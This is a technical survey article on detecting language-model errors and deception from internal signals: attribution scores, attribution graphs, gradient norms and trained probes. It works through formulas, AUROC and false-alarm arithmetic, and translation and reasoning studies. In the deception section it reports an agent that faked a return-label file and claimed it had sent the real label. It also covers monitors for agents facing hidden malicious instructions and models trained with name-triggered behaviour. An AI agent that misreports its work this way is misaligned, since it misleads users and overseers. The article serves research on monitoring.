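# Attribution scores, gradient norms and trained probes as detectors of language-model behaviour

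## How internal signals become a detector

A large language model is a neural network that writes an answer by repeatedly assigning probabilities to the possible next pieces of text and sampling one. People usually check an answer by reading it, but they often miss errors in fluent text and omissions of information they need. The network also computes a very large number of intermediate values for each piece of text, and anyone who runs the model can record them. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks produce their outputs, use these values to guess whether an answer is false, deceptive, unsafe, or the result of an unusual process inside the model.

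A *signal* is any quantity computed from a model's internals to classify its behaviour. A *detector* is a signal plus a rule, such as a threshold or a small classifier, for deciding from the signal whether the behaviour is present.

### From text to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, called its *embedding*. The embedding is the starting value of the *residual stream*, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. A running total may be a better picture of the stream than the "information highway" described in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), since layers add to the stream and never replace it.

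Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which move information between positions. For a given position, a head computes weights, summing to one, over that position and all earlier ones. It uses them to average transformed versions of the vectors at those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "A report about the Impressionists has". To predict "has" and not "have", the model needs information from the position of the singular "report", despite the nearer plural "Impressionists", and only attention can move that information. The rest of the layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately.

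Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the whole step for layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its share. (They leave out a rescaling step, normalisation, to keep the formula readable.) An *activation* is the vector that the model computes at a given layer and token position. In a model with 32 layers and vectors 4,096 numbers long, the residual stream alone supplies 131,072 numbers for every token, so anyone building a detector has to choose where to look and how to boil the numbers down.

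After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get one score, a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. The *softmax* function turns logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities: $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. For a three-token vocabulary with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Since the final vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads and MLPs, each logit is also a sum, with one term for each head and MLP. Ferrando and colleagues use these terms to measure how much each component adds directly to a prediction. Their method treats the normalisation as a constant and misses indirect effects. A head can matter a great deal by changing what later layers compute, even if it adds almost nothing to the logit itself.

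### Forward and backward passes

The computation from text to probabilities is the *forward pass*, and it yields the activations. Gradients take a *backward pass*, which has to start from a single number. Usually that number is a loss, which is high when the model gives some answer a low probability. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $r$ of $|r|$ tokens, the standard choice is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t=1}^{|r|} \log p(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}),$$

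the average negative log-probability of each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. A one-token answer with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69; at probability 0.01 the loss is 4.6. The answer does not have to be one that the model wrote. A researcher can compute the loss of any text.

The backward pass applies the chain rule from the loss back through each layer to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every activation and every weight (the numbers the model learned in training). Together these derivatives make up the *gradient*. If the derivative for one entry of an activation is 3, raising that entry by 0.01 would raise the loss by about 0.03. This holds only for small changes, so deleting the activation may change the loss by a very different amount than the gradient predicts.

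*Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of how computers take derivatives, explains that one backward pass gives the whole gradient when the output is a single number. Estimating the gradient by changing each weight in turn and measuring the loss takes $P+1$ forward passes for a model with $P$ weights, according to the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), and $P$ is in the billions for the models discussed here. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) estimates that computing a full gradient often takes four to five times as much computation as evaluating the function once. The computer also has to keep the values from the forward pass in memory until the backward pass has used them. A detector that needs only activations avoids this extra computation and memory use, because the model already computes the activations while writing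 the answer.

An *attribution score* measures how much an input token, or an internal part such as an attention head, contributed to a chosen output. A *gradient norm* is the length of the gradient of a loss or output with respect to chosen activations or weights. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while the model stays fixed.

The signals overlap in how they are computed, since many attribution methods also use gradients. Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, for example, estimates how an output would change if one internal activation were replaced with another. It covers every possible swap at once with two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas testing the swaps directly would take one forward pass each. Activations and gradients carry different information, though. *Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) describes an activation as a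 snapshot of what one layer represents, and the gradient over the weights as a record of how sensitive every parameter is to the current prediction.

### The behaviours

The task is always to decide, given a prompt and an answer, whether some behaviour is present. How researchers decide which examples count as positive depends on the behaviour.

False answers are the simplest case. Kamat and colleagues asked eleven models factual questions. Another language model compared each reply with the known answer and labelled it correct, incorrect or "did not answer". Replies with the last label show a further behaviour, *abstention*, where the model declines to answer.

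Deception is harder to define. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave software agents everyday errands and checked each agent's report against the log of its actions. They count a report as deceptive if it materially misleads the user about the task, the actions or the outcome, and they make no claim about intent. In one errand, an agent had to forward an email with a return label for a cabinet, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own text file under the original filename, emailed that, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent got the higher score for completing the task. Under this definition, a report with no false sentences can still be deceptive if it leaves out a failure that the agent had already seen. Detecting deception may therefore be a rather different task from detecting false statements.

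Unsafe compliance means giving help that the model should have refused. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) studies it in computer security, where it is often hard to tell defending a system from attacking one. A harmful request does not always lead to unsafe compliance, because the model may refuse.

The remaining behaviour is artificial. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer in two ways. The model should answer as well as it can when a prompt contains an "Alice-like" name, and follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contains a "Bob-like" name. On some questions the faulty rule gives the right answer, so the output is the same either way and only the process that produces it differs. These questions are a good test of whether an internal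 signal picks up anything that the text of the answer does not show.

### With and without examples of the behaviour

A *supervised* detector learns from labelled examples of the behaviour and of its absence. *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (2023) follows the usual procedure. It splits a set of answered questions into training and test portions, labels each answer as hallucinated (false) or not, and trains four classifiers, each on a different input: the softmax probabilities of the first answer token, attribution scores for that token, attention scores, or activations. Since all four learn from the same labels, differences in their results should mostly reflect the signal. They can also reflect the classifier, because the one for attributions had a different architecture to handle a number of scores that changes with the length of the question.

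The weak point of this recipe is its labels, because nobody has thousands of confirmed cases of a model hiding its aims. An *anomaly detector* doesn't need labelled cases. Researchers fit it only to normal examples, and it flags whatever differs from those, so they don't have to assume what bad behaviour will look like. Johnston and colleagues fitted theirs to easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with names of both kinds. The drawback is that the detector may flag any difference, including the increase in difficulty.

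In the middle case, normal examples are plentiful but there are only a few bad ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi (2026) trained probes with one to ten positive examples. On average, adding many negative examples worked better than keeping the two classes equal in size.

### Scoring a detector

Most of the experiments report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it with a correction for ties:

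$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-),$$

where $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the scores of a random positive and a random negative example.

AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each with one deceptive and one honest answer, in which the deceptive answer scores higher. For example, suppose three deceptive answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, which makes nine pairs. The deceptive answers at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than all three honest answers, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two of them. Eight of the nine pairs are therefore in the correct order, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.0.

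That calculation uses no threshold, but an alarm needs one. With a threshold of 0.65, the detector catches two of the three deceptive answers and flags no honest ones. At 0.35, it catches all three but also flags one honest answer. The receiver operating characteristic curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of positives caught against the share of negatives flagged at every possible threshold.

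Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is misleading when one class is much larger than the other. If an operator checks 100,000 reports from agents and 100 of them are deceptive, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time. AUROC does not have this problem, because it always compares one positive with one negative, however rare the positives are.

For the same reason, AUROC doesn't show how many alarms will be false. Zhang and colleagues report a probe for deceptive behaviour with an AUROC of 0.979. When the threshold let 2% of honest cases raise an alarm, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive ones; at 1% it caught 18.9%. Across the 100,000 reports, the 2% setting would catch about 57 of the 100 deceptive ones and flag 1,998 of the 99,900 honest ones, so about one alarm in 36 would be correct. Its accuracy would be about 98%, lower than the 99.9% achieved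 by never raising an alarm. The 1% setting would flag 999 honest reports but catch only about 19 deceptive ones, so about one alarm in 54 would be correct. The stricter threshold makes each alarm less trustworthy here because it halves the false alarms but loses two thirds of the correct ones.

The general formula for the share of alarms that are right, known as precision, appears in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026):

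$$\mathrm{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{p \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}},$$

where $p$ is how common the behaviour is, TPR is the share of positives that the detector catches and FPR is the share of negatives that it flags. When $p$ is tiny, the FPR term swamps the rest.

An AUROC near 0.98 can go with such weak detection if a few honest reports get the highest scores. Suppose 2% of honest reports score above every deceptive report, and the rest score below every deceptive report. The AUROC is then exactly 0.98, but a threshold that allows 1% false alarms catches no deceptive reports. Gao found something close to this in a test of agents facing malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. A probe with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, at a threshold that Gao had fixed beforehand for 5% false alarms. The test was small,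 with fewer than the 40 positive cases that Gao had set as a minimum. In two larger comparisons, monitors that combined activations with the visible text were useful, though less so than one might expect from their AUROCs. The AUROCs were 0.957 and 0.935, and the monitors caught 64% and 72% of positives, respectively, at the same 5% setting.

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a detector checks a harmless task ten times, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Alfano and colleagues point out that a service that blocks too many conversations is unusable.

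AUROC is still a reasonable way to compare signals. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) defends it against the charge that it misleads when events are rare, arguing that it measures how well scores separate two groups. The paper also says that no AUROC value shows that a model is useful. To decide whether to deploy a signal, an operator needs its hit rate at a tolerable false-alarm rate and an estimate of how rare the behaviour is.

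### Detection and explanation

A detector can pass all these tests without explaining why the model behaved as it did. An explanation has to identify the internal computation that produced the behaviour, but a signal can track a behaviour without helping to cause it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that researchers can train a successful probe on activations that have no causal connection to the output. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes found directions in activation space that flagged false answers, but pushing the model's activations along those directions corrected none of the answers.

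## Attribution scores and how they become detectors

Of the three signals, attribution scores come closest to an explanation, and they also have the most competing definitions. *Input attribution* scores the input tokens, and *component attribution* scores the model's internal parts. *Training-data attribution* scores each training example, often by comparing gradients between examples, so it belongs with the gradient detectors. Input and component attribution share nearly all their formulas, because a method that can score an embedding can also score an activation in a later layer.

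### One function, several answers

The methods disagree even on very small functions. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

with both inputs equal to 1, so that the output is 1. The baseline is (0, 0), where the output is 0. Either input alone would be enough to bring the output to 1. Something similar happens when a prompt states the same date twice and the model needs it only once.

*Gradient times input* is the cheapest method. For a token $t$ with embedding $x_t$ and a chosen output $F$, usually a logit, the score is the dot product

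$$a_t = \nabla_{x_t} F \cdot x_t .$$

At (1, 1) the sum is 2, well above the cap, so a small change in either input doesn't change the output. Both derivatives are therefore 0, and so are both scores. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that gradient methods of this sort account for the derivative of the output and not for its value. Deleting the inputs one at a time also gives each a score of 0, since $f(0,1) = f(1,0) = 1$, and the output falls only when both are deleted.

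*Integrated gradients* averages the gradient over the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$, and multiplies by the distance:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In the example, the line runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. Each derivative is 1 until $\alpha = 0.5$, while the sum is below the cap, and 0 after that. Each input therefore gets the average, 0.5. The two scores add up to $f(1,1) - f(0,0) = 1$ because the integral adds up the changes in the output along the path. The result depends on the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 1), the output is 1 along the whole path, so both inputs get 0. In practice, programmers replace the integral with an average over a number of points, each of which needs its own backward pass. Arras and colleagues left the method out of their comparison partly because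 users normally have no ground truth against which to choose a baseline.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* starts from the value of the output and divides it backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each input added. For a linear layer with $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$, the rule in Arras and colleagues is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j ,$$

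where $R_j$ is the relevance that has already reached unit $j$ and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Activation functions pass relevance back unchanged. If the example is a sum followed by a cap, a relevance of 1 goes back through the cap and the sum divides it into 0.5 and 0.5. But the same function also equals $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$. In that form the max term is 0 at (1, 1), the constant 1 absorbs all the relevance, and the inputs get nothing.

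Transformers also multiply activations together and normalise them, and the linear rule covers neither operation. The usual fix treats the attention weights and the normalisation scale as constants. A variant called AttnLRP divides relevance equally between the two factors of a product, so some relevance also reaches the computation that produced the attention weights.

The direct swap of activations whose effect attribution patching estimates is called *activation patching*. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write the estimate as

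$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}},$$

the change in the activation times the gradient on the clean run. (On one task they found only a weak match with true patching, with an $R^2$ of 0.27.) Starting from (1, 1) and replacing one input with 0, the estimate is $-1 \times 0 = 0$, which happens to be right. Starting from (0, 0) and putting in a 1, the gradient is 1 and each input scores 1. That is right too, since either input alone does raise the output by 1, but the two scores now add up to twice the joint effect.

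| Method | Question it responds to | Score of each input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input at (1, 1) | Would a tiny change here matter? | 0 |
| Deleting one input | Does the output need this input, given the other? | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | What is this input's share of the total rise from the baseline? | 0.5 |
| Relevance propagation (sum, then cap) | How much of the output's value traces back to this input? | 0.5 |
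| Attribution patching, (1, 1) towards 0 | Roughly, would the output change without this input? | 0 |
| Attribution patching, (0, 0) towards 1 | Roughly, would this input alone change the output? | 1 |

The choice of output also matters. A softmax flattens out much as the cap does, so when a token's probability is close to 1, the gradient of that probability is close to 0 with respect to every input. This is one reason to differentiate a logit instead, or the difference between the logits of two candidate answers.

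The formulas barely change for internal components. To compute gradient times input for a component, *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) subtracts its activation on a contrasting prompt from its activation on the first prompt and multiplies the difference by the gradient. This is attribution patching with the sign reversed. The paper's own method, which trains a mask to rank components, has the top score on a public benchmark for finding causally important components, with 5.6 against the runner-up's 1.95. But it learns one ranking for a whole task from many pairs of prompts, and a detector needs new scores for each answer. The detectors in the rest of this section all use gradients or relevance propagation.

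### From a list of scores to a feature

Longer prompts have more token scores, so researchers usually reduce the scores to a few features. Each choice of feature is based on a guess about what causes bad answers.

One guess is that a correct answer depends on a few relevant words, while a false one spreads its credit over many. The matching feature is the entropy of the scores,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j |a_j|}.$$

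The entropy is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ when ten tokens share the credit equally, and 0 when a single token has all of it. The maximum grows with the number of tokens, so entropies from texts of different lengths are not quite comparable.

In translation and summarisation, a researcher can add up the share of attribution that goes to the source text. The hypothesis is that a model that makes things up has stopped using the source and is only continuing its own text.

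Component attribution gives a fixed-length list of effects, such as one per attention head. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads yields 1,024 numbers for any prompt. These numbers may differ when a model reaches the same answer by a different route, which is why Johnston and colleagues tried attribution-patching features on their quirky models. The most elaborate option is to compute the components' effects on each other, join them into a graph, and describe the graph's shape. This assumes that a faulty calculation has a different structure from a sound one.

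### Translations that leave the source behind

Researchers tested the simpler guesses on translation models, which sometimes produce fluent sentences that have nothing to do with the source. Tang, Fomicheva and Specia studied a Romanian–English model in *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022). They had no labels for hallucination, so they used human quality ratings, counting translations rated below 25 out of 100 as hallucinated (567 sentences) and those above 85 as correct (3,134).

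They ran integrated gradients for each output token, with an empty source sentence as the baseline. Entropy over the source tokens averaged 3.91 for hallucinated translations and 3.51 for correct ones, which fits the guess that credit is more spread out in hallucinations. The groups overlap a lot, since each has a standard deviation of about 0.5. If both were normally distributed, entropy alone would have an AUROC of about 0.71. Longer source sentences could account for part of the gap.

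Tang and colleagues then trained a boosted-tree classifier on features of the scores to flag individual hallucinated tokens. It reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and the share of positives caught) of 0.61. That figure is hard to interpret because they report no baseline and labelled every token of a bad translation as hallucinated, including the tokens that were fine.

Fine-tuning the model with a penalty on high entropy raised BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, from 10.7 to 24.5 on the hallucinated set, compared with the same fine-tuning without the penalty. It also raised BLEU from 35.3 to 44.9 on sentences the model had already translated well. The penalty may simply have improved translation overall, so the result is weak evidence that spread-out credit causes hallucination.

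Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) ran the more careful study, *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*. They took sentences that an English–Chinese model translated reasonably well and altered them slightly by dropping letters, capitalising words or inserting a token at the start. Some of these changes made the model hallucinate. For example, with a few letters missing, a sentence about Republicans Abroad was translated as a notice about administrators' right to delete comments. The team collected 2,200 pairs, each with a normal and a hallucinated translation of almost the same sentence.

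They computed relevance for every source token and every earlier output token, scaled to add up to 1 at each step, and tested three hypotheses:

- Hallucinations draw less on the source. They did not. The share of credit going to the source was slightly higher, by about 0.1.
- Hallucinations rely on a small subset of source tokens. This held. The fraction of source tokens above a threshold was more than one standard deviation lower in hallucinations, although Xu and colleagues had picked the threshold that made the difference largest.
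- Credit stays on the same source tokens throughout the output. This held most strongly. In a normal translation the credit moves along the source as the output proceeds, and in a hallucination it hardly moves. The difference was 2.2 standard deviations for fluent hallucinations and 3.2 for repetitive ones.

The second result seems to contradict Tang and colleagues, who found credit more spread out in hallucinations. Tang and colleagues measured entropy separately at each output token, whereas Xu and colleagues averaged credit over the whole output first, which could explain the disagreement. Suppose a good translation of a ten-word sentence gives all its credit to a different source word at each step. Its entropy is 0 at every step, but its average credit is spread evenly over all ten words. A hallucination that always divides its credit equally among the same three words has a higher entropy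 at each step (1.10), but its average covers only those three words. If this is right, the order of averaging can reverse the direction of a signal. The studies also differ in language pair and attribution method, so this is only a possible explanation.

To detect hallucinations, Xu and colleagues trained a network of fewer than 400 parameters on nine features. These were the average credit of a few source tokens at the start and end of the sentence, and measures of how little the credit shifts. They trained the network on about 1,000 artificially damaged sentences and tested it on real translations. Bilingual annotators had labelled 189 hallucinations among the 423 German–English test examples and 111 among the 408 English–Chinese ones.

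| Detector (AUROC) | German–English | English–Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance propagation | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| Same features, from attention weights | 0.701 | 0.686 |
| Distance between multilingual sentence embeddings (LASER) | 0.895 | 0.753 |
| Fine-tuned multilingual model (XLM-R) | 0.456 | 0.933 |
| Translation-quality model (COMET-QE) | 0.824 | 0.894 |
| Translator's own probability | 0.377 | 0.498 |

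Nearly all of the performance came from the movement features. Removing them lowered the AUROC to 0.766 and 0.800, while it stayed at 0.927 and 0.961 without the start-and-end features. Attention weights performed poorly with otherwise the same features, which suggests that the attribution method mattered too.

These test sets contained far more hallucinations than ordinary use would, so Xu and colleagues also translated 10,000 news sentences and checked the 20 highest-scoring translations by hand. Nine of the 20 were hallucinations, the same as for XLM-R. When the relevance and LASER detectors both had to flag a translation, they flagged nine, with 89% precision. Xu and colleagues did not test a probe on the translator's activations, so the study shows that attribution outperforms several external detectors but not that it outperforms a simpler detector built on the same model.

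### Reasoning steps as graphs

Entropy and movement describe where credit falls on the input, but they don't describe the computation between input and output. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tried to use that computation in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. Chain-of-thought reasoning is the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. Their method, CRV, classifies each step as correct or incorrect. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta.

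The first stage makes the model's internals easier to interpret. An MLP's output is a dense vector whose entries rarely mean anything on their own. For each layer, Zhao and colleagues trained a *transcoder*, a wider network that imitates the MLP using many features, few of which are active for any given input. Each transcoder had 131,072 features and kept only the 128 strongest active at once. They then replaced the MLPs with the transcoders and did all later analysis on the altered model.

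The second stage builds an *attribution graph* at the last token of a reasoning step. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens. In the notation of He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, which builds on CRV, the edge from node $i$ to node $j$ has weight

$$w_{ij} = a_i \, v_{\text{in},j}^\top J_{ij}\, v_{\text{out},i}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $v_{\text{out},i}$ is the direction it adds to the residual stream, $v_{\text{in},j}$ is the direction feature $j$ responds to, and $J_{ij}$ maps one to the other. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how to compute all the edges into a target node with one backward pass from that node, holding the attention patterns fixed and blocking gradients from flowing through the features in between. Additional nodes represent whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce.

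Each edge weight is again gradient times activation. Everything between two nodes has been made linear, so the gradient is exact for the simplified model and no cap can hide an effect. In the example of $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, the edges into the capped unit would both be 1, because they describe what arrives before the cap applies. The drawback is that the graph describes a simplified copy of the model.

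In the third stage, Zhao and colleagues prune the graph to the nodes and edges that carry about 80% of the influence on the output, and summarise what remains in three groups of features. Global features include the number of active nodes and the probability and entropy of the next token. Node features describe how strong and influential the active features are, and which layers they are in. Topological features describe how densely the nodes connect, whether most paths run through a few hubs, whether the graph splits into separate pieces, and the length of the shortest path from prompt to output. A boosted-tree classifier takes all three groups as input and outputs a verdict.

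Zhao and colleagues used three datasets. Two consisted of generated Boolean and arithmetic expressions, and they labelled a step in these only if a program and a larger language model gave it the same label. The third was GSM8K, a set of school word problems, which the larger model labelled alone. Since a later step can be correct arithmetic on a wrong number, they discarded all steps after the first error.

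| Detector (AUROC) | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRV | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |
| Best score from output probabilities | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| Best untrained score from hidden states | 0.536 | 0.694 | 0.565 |
| Linear probe | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.559 |
| Small neural-network probe | 0.536 | 0.544 | 0.560 |

CRV performs best on every dataset, and by a wide margin on arithmetic, but it raises many false alarms. At the threshold that catches 95% of arithmetic errors, it also flags 37% of correct steps. Because only 1.2% of arithmetic steps were wrong, about one alarm in 33 would be right. On GSM8K, catching 95% of errors means flagging 80% of correct steps, and about 8% of alarms would be right, compared with 6.6% if steps were flagged at random. The Boolean figure is based on only about 50 errors in the test portion, because 0.2% of the 126,624 steps were wrong.

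The comparison with probes seems less reliable than it appears in the table. Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations over each step and chose the best layer on a small validation set. For Boolean expressions and GSM8K they chose layer 0, the token embeddings, before the model has computed anything. A probe on that layer can detect little beyond which tokens a step contains. Errors are so rare on the Boolean task that a small validation set would contain only a handful, so the choice of layer may have been close to random. Some layer of the model would probably do better on arithmetic, where the probes barely beat guessing and the model's output probabilities alone reach 0.765.

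It is also unclear how much the graph itself contributes. When Zhao and colleagues removed one group of features at a time on arithmetic, the AUROC fell from 0.925 to 0.883 without the node features, to 0.896 without the global ones and to 0.909 without the topological ones. Removing the topological features therefore had the smallest effect, even though the graph's shape is the rationale for the method. The node features, which describe the strength and influence of individual transcoder features, mattered most, and a researcher could read the strengths from the transcoders without building a graph.

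They also computed the graph at the last token before the step being judged. This lowered the AUROC to 0.860 on arithmetic and barely changed it on GSM8K (0.703 against 0.702). The earlier graph cannot contain the faulty calculation, because the model has not written that step yet. So at least on GSM8K, CRV may partly be detecting that a mistake is likely, for instance because the problem is hard.

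Transfer between tasks was poor.

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

Two of the values are below 0.5, so in those cases the classifier ranks correct steps as slightly more suspicious than wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model fails in different ways on different tasks. One classifier trained on all three tasks does nearly as well as the single-task classifiers on arithmetic and GSM8K, but using it on a new task requires labelled errors from that task.

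Zhao and colleagues used the graph to repair an error in two cases. In the first, the model was given (7\*((5+9)+7)), added 5 and 9, and then multiplied by 7 too early. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph contained a very active last-layer feature that tended to occur with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model added first and reached the correct answer, 147. In the second case, they strengthened a multiplication feature and corrected a sign error. These results are encouraging, but they do not report how often such repairs fail or whether the same edit would damage correct steps.

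CRV needs a trained transcoder for every layer and a new graph for every reasoning step. Zhao and colleagues say this takes orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods in their table, and they do not propose CRV for everyday monitoring. They trained the transcoders on 32 high-end GPUs. All their results come from one model.

### Later uses of attribution graphs

He and colleagues applied the same method to code, with one graph per line, using Google's small Gemma 2 2B model. The AUROC was 0.799 for Python, 0.681 for Java and 0.722 for C++, while scores based on output probabilities or untrained hidden-state measures had AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.59. The baselines didn't include a trained probe, so the doubt about CRV applies here too.

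They describe transfer between programming languages as robust, which overstates the results. The AUROCs for a classifier trained on one language and tested on another run from 0.532 to 0.622, and the best result on C++ (0.593) is about the same as an untrained baseline (0.591). The way the features cluster also counts against a universal signature of error. Zhao and colleagues plotted their graph features in two dimensions and found that the incorrect steps formed a dense cluster inside the wider cloud of correct ones. He and colleagues found the reverse, with correct lines clustered inside the cloud of incorrect ones, but called this consistent with the earlier finding.

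In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for a different fault, written reasoning that does not reflect how the model reached its answer, even if every step is true. To save computation, they trace graphs only from a few informative tokens in each sentence. A small network compresses each graph into a vector, and the vectors for successive sentences form an "internal" chain. They build an "external" chain from the model's middle-layer activations on the same sentences, and use the distance between the two chains as the score. They report the best results so far on four datasets. Because both chains come from the model's internals, a large distance does not necessarily mean that the text misrepresents the computation.

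The gains are smaller on open-ended material. In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) took 150 answers about images, 100 of them hallucinated, and trained a classifier on five properties of the graphs. It reached an AUROC of 0.68. Their random classifier scored 0.55 on the same data, which indicates how noisy such a small sample is. Credit was very slightly less spread out in the hallucinated answers, with an entropy of 3.71 against 3.75. This entropy is computed over internal features, not words, so it does not directly contradict the translation result, but it is evidence against a general rule that false answers have diffuse causes.

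The evidence is also mixed on whether errors come from relying on the wrong part of the prompt. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests this idea on models that refine a whole passage over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. On puzzles that required following a chain of facts past distractors, attribution stayed on the relevant chain in the 69 failures as well as in the 286 successes. By contrast, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) describes a failed mathematics problem in which nearly all the attribution went to the marker at the start of the text and very little to the reasoning in the prompt. A detector that checks whether attribution falls on the relevant facts might catch the mathematics error, but it would miss the 69 wrong answers to the puzzles.

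## Gradient norms and gradient directions as detectors

Most attribution methods multiply a gradient by an activation and credit the result to a token or a component. A gradient detector instead uses the gradient's length or direction as evidence about the whole answer.

### Choosing a gradient

A prompt's gradient depends on the loss, so a researcher has to choose a loss first. If it is the loss on the model's own answer, the gradient shows which changes would make that answer more or less likely. The alternative is to attach a *fixed reply*, such as "Sure", to every prompt and use the loss on that. Fixed replies make prompts easier to compare because the answers no longer differ in length and wording, but the calculation then leaves out the model's actual answer.

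The researcher also has to choose whether to take the gradient with respect to activations or weights. A gradient over one activation has as many entries as the activation, perhaps 4,096, while a gradient over all the weights has billions. Storing even a few gradients of that size is a problem, so detectors that use weight gradients usually keep only those for certain matrices.

A detector can use the length of a gradient or its direction. The length, or gradient norm, is a single number, so it needs only a threshold. To use the direction, the detector compares it with a reference, typically the average gradient of some labelled examples. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, the dot product of two gradients divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

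### The gradient at the last layer

For the matrix that produces the logits, the gradient is simple enough to write out in full. Let $h$ be the final vector, $W$ the matrix, $z = Wh$ the logits and $p$ the softmax probabilities. Let $y$ be a vector with a 1 at the target token and 0 everywhere else. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_{\text{target}} = -z_{\text{target}} + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

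Its derivative with respect to logit $z_i$ is $p_i - y_i$. Each logit is $z_i = \sum_k W_{ik} h_k$, so the chain rule gives $(p_i - y_i)\,h_k$ for the weight $W_{ik}$. Written as a matrix,

$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = (p - y)\,h^\top, \qquad \|\nabla_W \mathcal{L}\| = \|p - y\| \cdot \|h\| .$$

Suppose $\|h\| = 10$ and the vocabulary has two tokens. If the target has probability 0.9, then $p - y$ is $(-0.1, 0.1)$, whose length is 0.141, and the gradient norm is 1.41. At probability 0.6 the norm is 5.66. But a target with probability 0.9 also gives 5.66 if $\|h\|$ is 40. The norm mixes confidence with the size of the activation, and a threshold on it can't separate the two. (Most language models normalise the final vector just before this step, which should keep $\|h\|$ within a fairly narrow range. In those models the last-layer norm is mostly a measure of confidence.)

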